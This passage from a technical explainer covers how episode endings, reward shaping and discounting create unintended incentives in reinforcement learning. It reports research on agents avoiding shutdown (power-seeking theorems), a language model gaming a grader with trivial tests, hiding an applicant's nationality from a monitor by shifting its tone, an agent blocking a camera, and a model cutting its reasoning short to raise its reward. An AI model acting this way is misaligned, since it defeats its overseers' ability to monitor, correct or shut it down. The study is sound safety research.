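The discriminator changes as the agent does, so this calculation describes the incentive at one moment in training. But even a perfect discriminator wouldn't remove the incentive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers one that gives a fixed reward R whenever the agent does what the expert would do and 0 otherwise. In the same three states, going back and forth forever is then worth R/(1 − γ²), while following the expert is worth R(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 these are 50.3R and 1.99R, and going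 back and forth is better at any γ above 0.618.

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot has to keep moving without falling. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on this task with a discriminator that output 0.5 for every input, so the agent got the same positive reward on every step until it fell. It reached about a third of the expert's score without using any demonstrations, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good result on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned anything from the expert.

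Their repair is to let the discriminator judge the ending too. They extend each finished episode with an absorbing state, mark it with an extra input, and learn its reward like any other. If the last ordinary reward is r and the absorbing state's reward is rₐ, the return from the last step is

r + γrₐ + γ²rₐ + … = r + γrₐ/(1−γ).

In the three-state example, suppose D is 0.5 for everything the expert does, including staying in the absorbing state. Each of these steps then gives a reward of 0.69, so following the expert is worth 69.3, while going back and forth forever is worth 34.8. On Hopper, the correction instead discourages ending the episode. A good expert rarely falls, so the discriminator learns to associate the absorbing state with the agent and gives that state a low reward.

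Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. People provided 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. The agent failed completely with the positive reward and no correction, but quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations when the correction was used.

Allowing both positive and negative rewards doesn't by itself prevent unintended incentives. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily identifies the agent's clumsy behaviour, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues apply the same absorbing-state correction to AIRL.

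*DERAIL* (2020) adapts the three-state example into two tasks in which the agent can either alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a fixed bias does well on one and badly on the other. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the correction turns a finite-length task into an infinite one and requires extra code around each environment.

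A simpler approach is to choose the sign by hand. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) restricts its learned rewards to negative values in a landing task, where an ending usually means success. This works if the designer knows what endings mean, but fails if some are good and others bad. A learned reward for the absorbing state has a similar limit unless the agent can see which ending it reached, because a single reward for all endings can't distinguish landing from crashing.

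### Potentials left over at the end

Potential-based reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, can create the same kind of incentive by accident. With a constant discount, as shown earlier, the additions sum to γ^T·Φ(end) − Φ(start), and a potential left over at the end can change the ranking of policies. The same happens when discounts vary. Write γₜ for the discount on step t and Γₜ for the product of all discounts before it, with Γ₀ = 1. The shaping term on step t then contributes

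Γₜ[γₜΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = Γₜ₊₁Φ(sₜ₊₁) − ΓₜΦ(sₜ).

The first part of each contribution cancels the second part of the next. After T steps, what remains is

Γ_T·Φ(end) − Φ(start).

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, each one step from the start. The first goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ (omitting the start state's potential, which is subtracted from both), so the agent wrongly chooses the first goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

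An earlier proposal left out the shaping term on the final step. Grześ shows that this only moves the problem back one step, because the potential of the state before the goal is then left over. The correct condition is Φ(end) = 0, which makes the last shaping term −Φ(s). This can be a large penalty for reaching the goal if nearby states have high potential, but it is needed to cancel the bonuses the agent collected on the way. Grześ also shows that with several agents, a leftover potential can create a new Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

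With transition-dependent discounts, the condition holds automatically if the designer uses the task's own discount in the shaping term. A termination has γ(s, a, s′) = 0, so Γ_T is zero and the potential of the next state doesn't matter. The error returns if the shaping code uses a constant 0.99 on every step, and it also affects soft termination. If the task's discount on a transition is 0.1 and the next state has a potential of 10, shaping with 0.99 instead of 0.1 adds an unwanted 8.9. For runs that never end, Γ_T·Φ(s_T) must shrink to 0 as T grows, which it does if the potentials are bounded and the product of the discounts goes to 0.

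Grześ applies the zero to any state where a run stops, including at a time limit. That is right if the algorithm treats the stop as a termination. If it bootstraps past the limit, the next state should keep its ordinary potential. In a shaped task, the learned value of that state is V(s′) − Φ(s′), so the update target is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r + γV(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ(s′) cancels only if the shaping term includes it, so setting it to 0 at a time limit would lower the target by γΦ(s′).

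### Ending an episode as a penalty

Designers also use episode endings to create incentives on purpose. *DeepMimic* (2018) trains simulated characters to perform movements such as running, and ends the episode when the torso or head touches the ground. The character gets no reward for the rest of the episode, which discourages falling. This rule also keeps the training data useful, because otherwise most of the early data would show characters struggling on the ground.

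Ending an episode on the transition to s′ replaces γV(s′) with 0, so the penalty is larger when V(s′) is larger. With γ close to 1, the agent loses almost 50 if V(s′) is 50. If V(s′) is 0.5, as it might be shortly before a time limit, the agent loses very little and may accept a fall for a small gain.

If V(s′) is negative, ending the episode without a penalty gives a higher return than continuing, as in the corridor where a reward of −1 per step made the pit the best choice. The penalty needed to prevent this depends on how far the agent is from its goal. If a walking robot gets −1 per step and 20 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, continuing is worth −27.3 at γ = 0.99, so Alice would need a penalty of more than about 27 for falling. A robot further from the goal needs a larger penalty, but 100 is always enough here, because −1 per step forever is worth −100.

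Some designers therefore make the penalty explicit. *Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in Clutter* (2024) trains a drone to choose its speed as it flies among obstacles, and subtracts an amount proportional to the squared speed from the reward when an episode terminates. The paper rejects a penalty for flying close to obstacles, which would give the drone more frequent feedback, because a separate planner chooses the path and passing close to an obstacle doesn't necessarily make a crash more likely.

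*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) proposes a more general remedy of setting the value after every termination deliberately low, whatever the sign of the rewards. This always makes failure look bad to the agent, but it makes success look bad too. The paper argues that this is acceptable because the agent will keep looking for better ways to succeed. That is tolerable while the agent is exploring, but an agent may avoid a goal that looks worse than carrying on, as Knox and Stone's circling agents did.

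Penalising failure by ending the episode is harder when there are many ways to fail. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) train a four-legged robot under more than 60 limits on its joint forces, speeds and posture. Training failed completely when any violation ended the episode. They suggest that an untrained robot always violates some limit, so it never gets any reward to learn from.

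Constraints as Terminations gives each violation a probability δ of ending the rewards, though the simulation continues. Larger violations have a higher δ. In effect, each step has the discount γ(1−δ), and the method also multiplies the reward on that step by 1−δ. For the most serious kinds of violation, such as a robot's body hitting the ground, δ can reach 1. For the others, its maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can make mistakes early and learn to recover from them.

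On flat ground in simulation, averaged over four training runs, the results were as follows:

| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| End at any violation | 0 | – |
| δ up to 1 for every limit | 0 | – |
| N-P3O, which builds the limits into the policy update | 593 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 | 0.5% |

The method requires non-negative rewards, because with negative rewards a violation would reduce later losses and become attractive. With non-negative rewards and δ = 1, a violating action is worth 0, so it can never be better than a safe one. With δ = 0.25, the robot loses only a quarter of its future reward, so a large enough gain can still make a violation worthwhile.

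Chane-Sane and colleagues also tested the policies on a real robot, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles. The robot succeeded in 79% of attempts overall, but in only 42.5% when climbing stairs sideways, where it often failed to start. With a policy trained to treat following the commanded speed as another constraint, instead of being rewarded for it, the robot succeeded in 85% of attempts on those stairs and 91% overall. It also exceeded the torque limit more often, 1.7% of the time instead of 0.5%. They attribute this to the policy being more likely to try unsafe movements to follow commands.

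*SoloParkour* (2024) uses the same method for a robot that crosses obstacles by sight, again with some limits strict from the start and others that tighten during training. It takes the square root of each violation before computing δ, which makes the method less sensitive to extreme values. A designer who uses termination as a penalty therefore still has to tune how fast δ grows and its maximum, much like the size of an ordinary penalty.

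## Unintended incentives from the length of the horizon

An agent that discounts can gain by delaying a penalty, as well as by ending the episode to escape it. Suppose a robot must eventually receive a penalty of 100, and γ is 0.99. Receiving it now is worth −100 and receiving it one step later is worth −99, so the robot gains 1 by waiting and should wait if the penalty for doing so is below 1. On the next step it faces the same choice and should wait again.

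If each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.9 and γ = 0.99, waiting forever is worth −0.9/(1−0.99) = −90, which is better than taking the penalty of 100 immediately. After 112 steps, the robot's undiscounted waiting penalties total more than 100, and it still faces the original penalty of 100. A deadline doesn't remove the incentive to wait. If the robot can wait at most N steps, waiting until the deadline and then taking the original penalty is worth −(90 + 10γᴺ), which is better than −100 for every N ≥ 1.

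The robot should also wait if the penalty grows by 1% per step, because a penalty of 101 on the next step is discounted to slightly less than 100. After 1,000 steps the penalty has grown to about 2.1 million, but its discounted value at the start is only −90. In general, the robot will accept a penalty of up to (1−γ)C per step to postpone a penalty of C, or let the postponed penalty grow by a factor of up to 1/γ per step. For a penalty of 100, raising γ to 0.9999 reduces these limits to 0.01 per step and 0.01% growth per step.

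This robot is consistent because it plans to wait and then waits. The earlier hospital robot planned to do maintenance but never started, because it replanned on every step and put the work off again. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* calls that problem the Procrastinator's Peril.

### When waiting always looks better

Removing the discount (setting γ = 1) can make an agent wait forever. Suppose it can stop at any step n and collect a prize of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Stopping one step later is always better, so there is no best policy. An agent that waits whenever the next prize is larger never stops, so it never collects a prize.

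With γ = 0.99, stopping at step n gives a discounted return of γⁿ⁻¹(1 − 1/n), which reaches its maximum of about 0.82 at both step 10 and step 11. Waiting one more step increases the return only while n is below 1/√(1−γ), so at γ = 0.9999 the agent should stop at step 100 or 101. The problem can't arise in this form in a finite environment, because the prize depends on n and the state would have to record n, which has no upper limit.

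Discounting doesn't stop an agent from putting off its reward forever if rewards have no upper limit. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) considers the St. Petersburg game, a gamble whose payout is always finite but has an infinite average. After each game, the agent may give up its winnings and pay a fee to play again. Its winnings are always worth less than the average payout of another game, so it keeps paying to play and never keeps a prize. Delaying the next game by a step at γ = 0.99 doesn't change this, because 0.99 times an infinite average is still infinite.

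### Discounting and open options

A higher discount factor can also give an agent more reason to keep its options open. Suppose a robot can either shut down or go to a junction, from which it can enter any one of three rooms and stay there. Each of these five states gives a fixed reward on every step the robot spends there, and we draw the five rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Write x for the reward in the shutdown state, j for the junction and m for the best of the three rooms. After multiplying by 1−γ, the two choices are worth

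shut down: x

go to the junction: (1−γ)j + γm.

Since x is uniform, the chance that it is the smaller of the two equals the average of the second expression. On average j is ½ and m is ¾, so going to the junction is optimal with probability

(1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = ½ + γ/4.

This probability is 50% at γ = 0, 62.5% at γ = 0.5 and almost 75% at γ = 0.99. With 99 rooms instead of three, it is about 98.5% at γ = 0.99. If the robot has to pass through ten states with random rewards before it can choose a room, γ¹⁰ replaces γ in the formula. The probability with three rooms is then 58.7% at γ = 0.9 and 72.6% at γ = 0.99. Options therefore affect the choice less when γ is lower or when they are further away.

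Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a general theory of this effect. They define an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

The average runs over reward functions. The formula subtracts the current state's reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the example, the robot's power is ½ in the shutdown state and ¾ at the junction for every γ. Here γ changes only how often the more powerful position is the better choice.

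Their theorems start from any reward function, without assuming uniform rewards, and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. One action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with a second, if at least as many rearrangements favour the first as favour the second. The proof requires that what the agent can do after the first action include a copy of what it can do after the second. Because of this symmetry, swapping the rewards of matching states turns every rearrangement that favours the second action into one that favours the first.

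One set of results holds for every γ from 0 to 1, but only if the copy matches step by step. The robot example fails this test because the robot passes through the junction on its way to a room but enters the shutdown state directly. It would pass if the robot could also stay at the junction. The results for average reward require only a weaker condition, which depends on where the agent can end up and not on how it gets there. A shutdown state leads nowhere else, so if the agent could end up in several other places, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where being caught leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of possible ways to continue.

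"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" doesn't extend the shutdown result to values of γ just below 1, and only conjectures that optimal policies there tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. The earlier results on Blackwell optimality close part of this gap. In a finite environment, a reward function's values can be rearranged among the states in only finitely many ways, so above some γ every optimal policy for each rearrangement also has the highest average reward. The shutdown result then carries over if no two long-run outcomes have the same average reward. How high γ must be depends on the environment and the rewards.

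Several assumptions limit what follows for a real task:

- The shutdown state gives its own reward forever, like any other state. In an ordinary episodic task it gives 0, and the sign of the other rewards matters again. If the rooms' rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, a robot with γ near 1 should avoid shutdown in 7 cases out of 8. If all other rewards are negative, it should always shut down.
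- Counting rearrangements doesn't give the probability that a designer will choose a reward of that kind. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards. If Alice gives a reward of 1 in the shutdown state and 0 elsewhere, shutting down is optimal.
- Seeking power can be a detour. In one of their environments, an action leads to a state with power ¾ instead of ⅔, yet it is optimal for only a third of uniformly drawn reward functions.

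### From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorems describe optimal policies in finite environments that the agent fully observes, and Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace optimality with the weaker condition that changing the decision-maker's target, such as its reward function, can redirect its choices towards many different outcomes. They show that a range of decision procedures meet this condition, including some that are far from optimal.

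*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that may have learned any goal compatible with its training rewards. If the agent reached neither the shutdown state nor some other state where it could remain during training, swapping their rewards leaves the training data unchanged. The agent can receive the other state's reward repeatedly but shutdown's only once, which favours avoiding shutdown if the discount factor γ is high enough. For example, if the other state is ten steps further away and gives the same reward on every step as shutdown gives once, γ must be above about 0.84 for the other state to be worth more.

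Researchers disagree about how much such arguments show. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither these theorems nor the leading informal arguments support a claim strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for many goals but points out that this predicts little about what an agent will choose, because the agent often can't rank its options by power. It predicts more if the agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost, and cites Turner's own argument that reward is not what trained policies optimize.

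These objections make it harder to predict a particular system's behaviour from a theorem, but they don't change which behaviour is optimal under the designer's objective. If Alice chooses a high γ and lets the robot collect rewards only while it is running, the objective favours staying on, whether or not training produces a policy that does so.

### Short horizons with foresighted approval

An agent with γ = 0 gains nothing from staying on to collect later rewards, but a short horizon strengthens the incentive to postpone penalties. Such an agent would accept an immediate penalty of anything up to 100 to delay a penalty of 100 by one step. Someone else therefore has to consider the later consequences of its actions.

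Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that a human or a separate model (the overseer) should do this. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. On each step, training reinforces the action with the highest

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Rewards on later steps don't affect the training of the current one. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, provided the overseer sees why each step is useful.

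MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward from an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward from the last step also reinforces the step that set it up, but under MONA it doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state and the current rewards and approval, but nothing else. It can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

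The researchers compared the two training methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward when the code passed them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Over ten runs, its recorded reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on separate tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they think this subtly affected what it learned.

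In another environment, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text. The correct decision matched nationality 100% of the time and the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed the nationality but kept the correct answer, its score dropped sharply. With MONA, the change made no difference, and the model scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality.

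In the remaining environment, a grid, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, with a reward of 1 per box and a penalty of 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both, and without a discount the second box's reward offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. With MONA the agent did the intended task, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the task and too short for the camera-blocking strategy.

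A fourth environment gave no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to make two agents collude in a series of auctions, but the agents explored collusion and then went back to competing, as they did under MONA.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, for the Go program AlphaGo to learn Move 37 this way, because experts at first took the move for a mistake. They prove that with ideal approval MONA finds the policy with the highest total reward. But if the reward has a loophole, that policy may exploit it, so the proof doesn't describe a case where MONA is safe without giving up good strategies. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

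MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write code that returns the expected answer to each test. A shorter horizon also does not always reduce long-range effects. Farquhar and colleagues give an environment where an agent that looks one step ahead happens to get a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. An agent could likewise find a multi-step reward hack by chance, although they consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for one.

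### Long-range incentives in a learner with γ = 0

Setting γ to 0 in the learning algorithm may not be enough to make a learner short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which the agent's reward depends on its current action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
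|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's reward by 1, so cooperating is optimal only when γ is above 0.5. A learner with γ = 0 should defect, and simple policy-gradient learners almost always did.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Learners that always cooperate get 0 per step and learners that always defect get −0.5, so the method tends to copy the cooperators, even though each learner's own updates use only the current step's reward. Cooperation was more common with large populations and frequent replacement. It appeared even when learners were replaced after every step, probably because a learner that cooperates now is likely to have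 cooperated on the step before.

Q-learning with γ = 0 and no population also kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It estimated the value of defecting largely from periods when it had already been defecting, and the value of cooperating largely from periods when it had already been cooperating, so its estimates mixed up the effect of the current action with that of the previous one.

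Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment on every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to its original level, although it still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service where recommendations change what users like. There, population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built the influence of recommendations on users' interests into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can strengthen this influence but doesn't measure its size in a real service.

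Alice could introduce the same kind of selection without population-based training. If she trains many robots with γ = 0 and keeps the one with the best score over a whole episode, she selects for long-range effects that none of the robots were rewarded for during training.

Approval can bring back the incentive that a short horizon was supposed to remove if it depends on what actually happens next. In a later experiment with the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement of the rewritten application with the outcome when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The rewriting model still trained on only one step, but it learned to pass on nationality through the tone of its text because the fixed copy responded to that tone.

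### Discounting in language models that reason

A more everyday use of γ is in training language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Each step is a token (a word or part of a word), and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct. Without a discount, the expected return is the model's accuracy, so a long correct answer gets the same return as a short one. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that the usual methods for training language models on human feedback haven't used discounting, but that reasoning may require it.

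Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, train models with the reward

γᴷ · (1 if the answer is correct) + a reward for correct formatting,

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They prove that, for any finite set of policies, a γ close enough to 1 selects the policies with the highest accuracy and, among those, the ones with the shortest correct answers on average.

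How close γ must be to 1 depends on how much reasoning the problem needs. If 200 more tokens raise accuracy from 80% to 90%, the longer answer has a higher expected discounted return only when γ²⁰⁰ is above 8/9, or γ is above about 0.9994. If the same improvement takes 2,000 tokens, γ must be above about 0.99994. A discount that removes padding from easy problems can therefore remove useful reasoning from hard ones.

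Ayoub and colleagues trained four fairly small open models on mathematics with and without a discount. These are some of the results:

| Model and test | Accuracy without / with discount | Tokens without / with discount |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.1% / 91.1% | 218 / 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% / 81.1% | 125 / 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% / 64.6% | 491 / 385 |
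| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% / 19.3% | 1,264 / 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% / 35.7% | 1,060 / 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, OLYMPIAD | 35.1% / 34.8% | 798 / 684 |

Answers became 13–37% shorter in these rows, with little change in accuracy on the larger tests. The gain on AIME amounts to fewer than two of its 30 problems. Accuracy stayed similar partly because the researchers kept only values of γ that had matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, then picked the one with the shortest answers. When they varied γ on another small model, lower values continued to shorten the answers but could also reduce accuracy.

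A model that changes too quickly during training can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason, so the training penalised large departures from a recent version of the model. Discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5–1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

A small penalty per token has nearly the same effect as a discount when γ is very close to 1, but the two differ on long, uncertain problems. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem by generating 2,000 tokens, and gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for giving up immediately. At γ = 0.9995, trying is worth 0.11. With a penalty of 0.0005 per token instead, trying is worth −0.7, so the model should give up. The discount shrinks the reward for a correct answer but can't make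 the value of trying negative.

In other experiments, discounting damaged the model's reasoning. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), setting γ too low for the correctness reward reduced performance. The model switched approaches more often, quickly abandoning those that didn't seem to lead immediately to a correct answer. A low γ worked better for a separate repetition penalty, since it concentrated the penalty on the repeated tokens. The training therefore used a different discount factor for each reward.

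*InftyThink+* (2026) tests a related method on a model that reasons in several rounds. The method multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls with each extra round. With a budget of ten rounds, using a second round reduces the reward by 1%, 10% or 14%, depending on which of three formulas sets the factor. In the experiments, the model raised this factor partly by ending its reasoning too early, instead of learning to reason more effectively.
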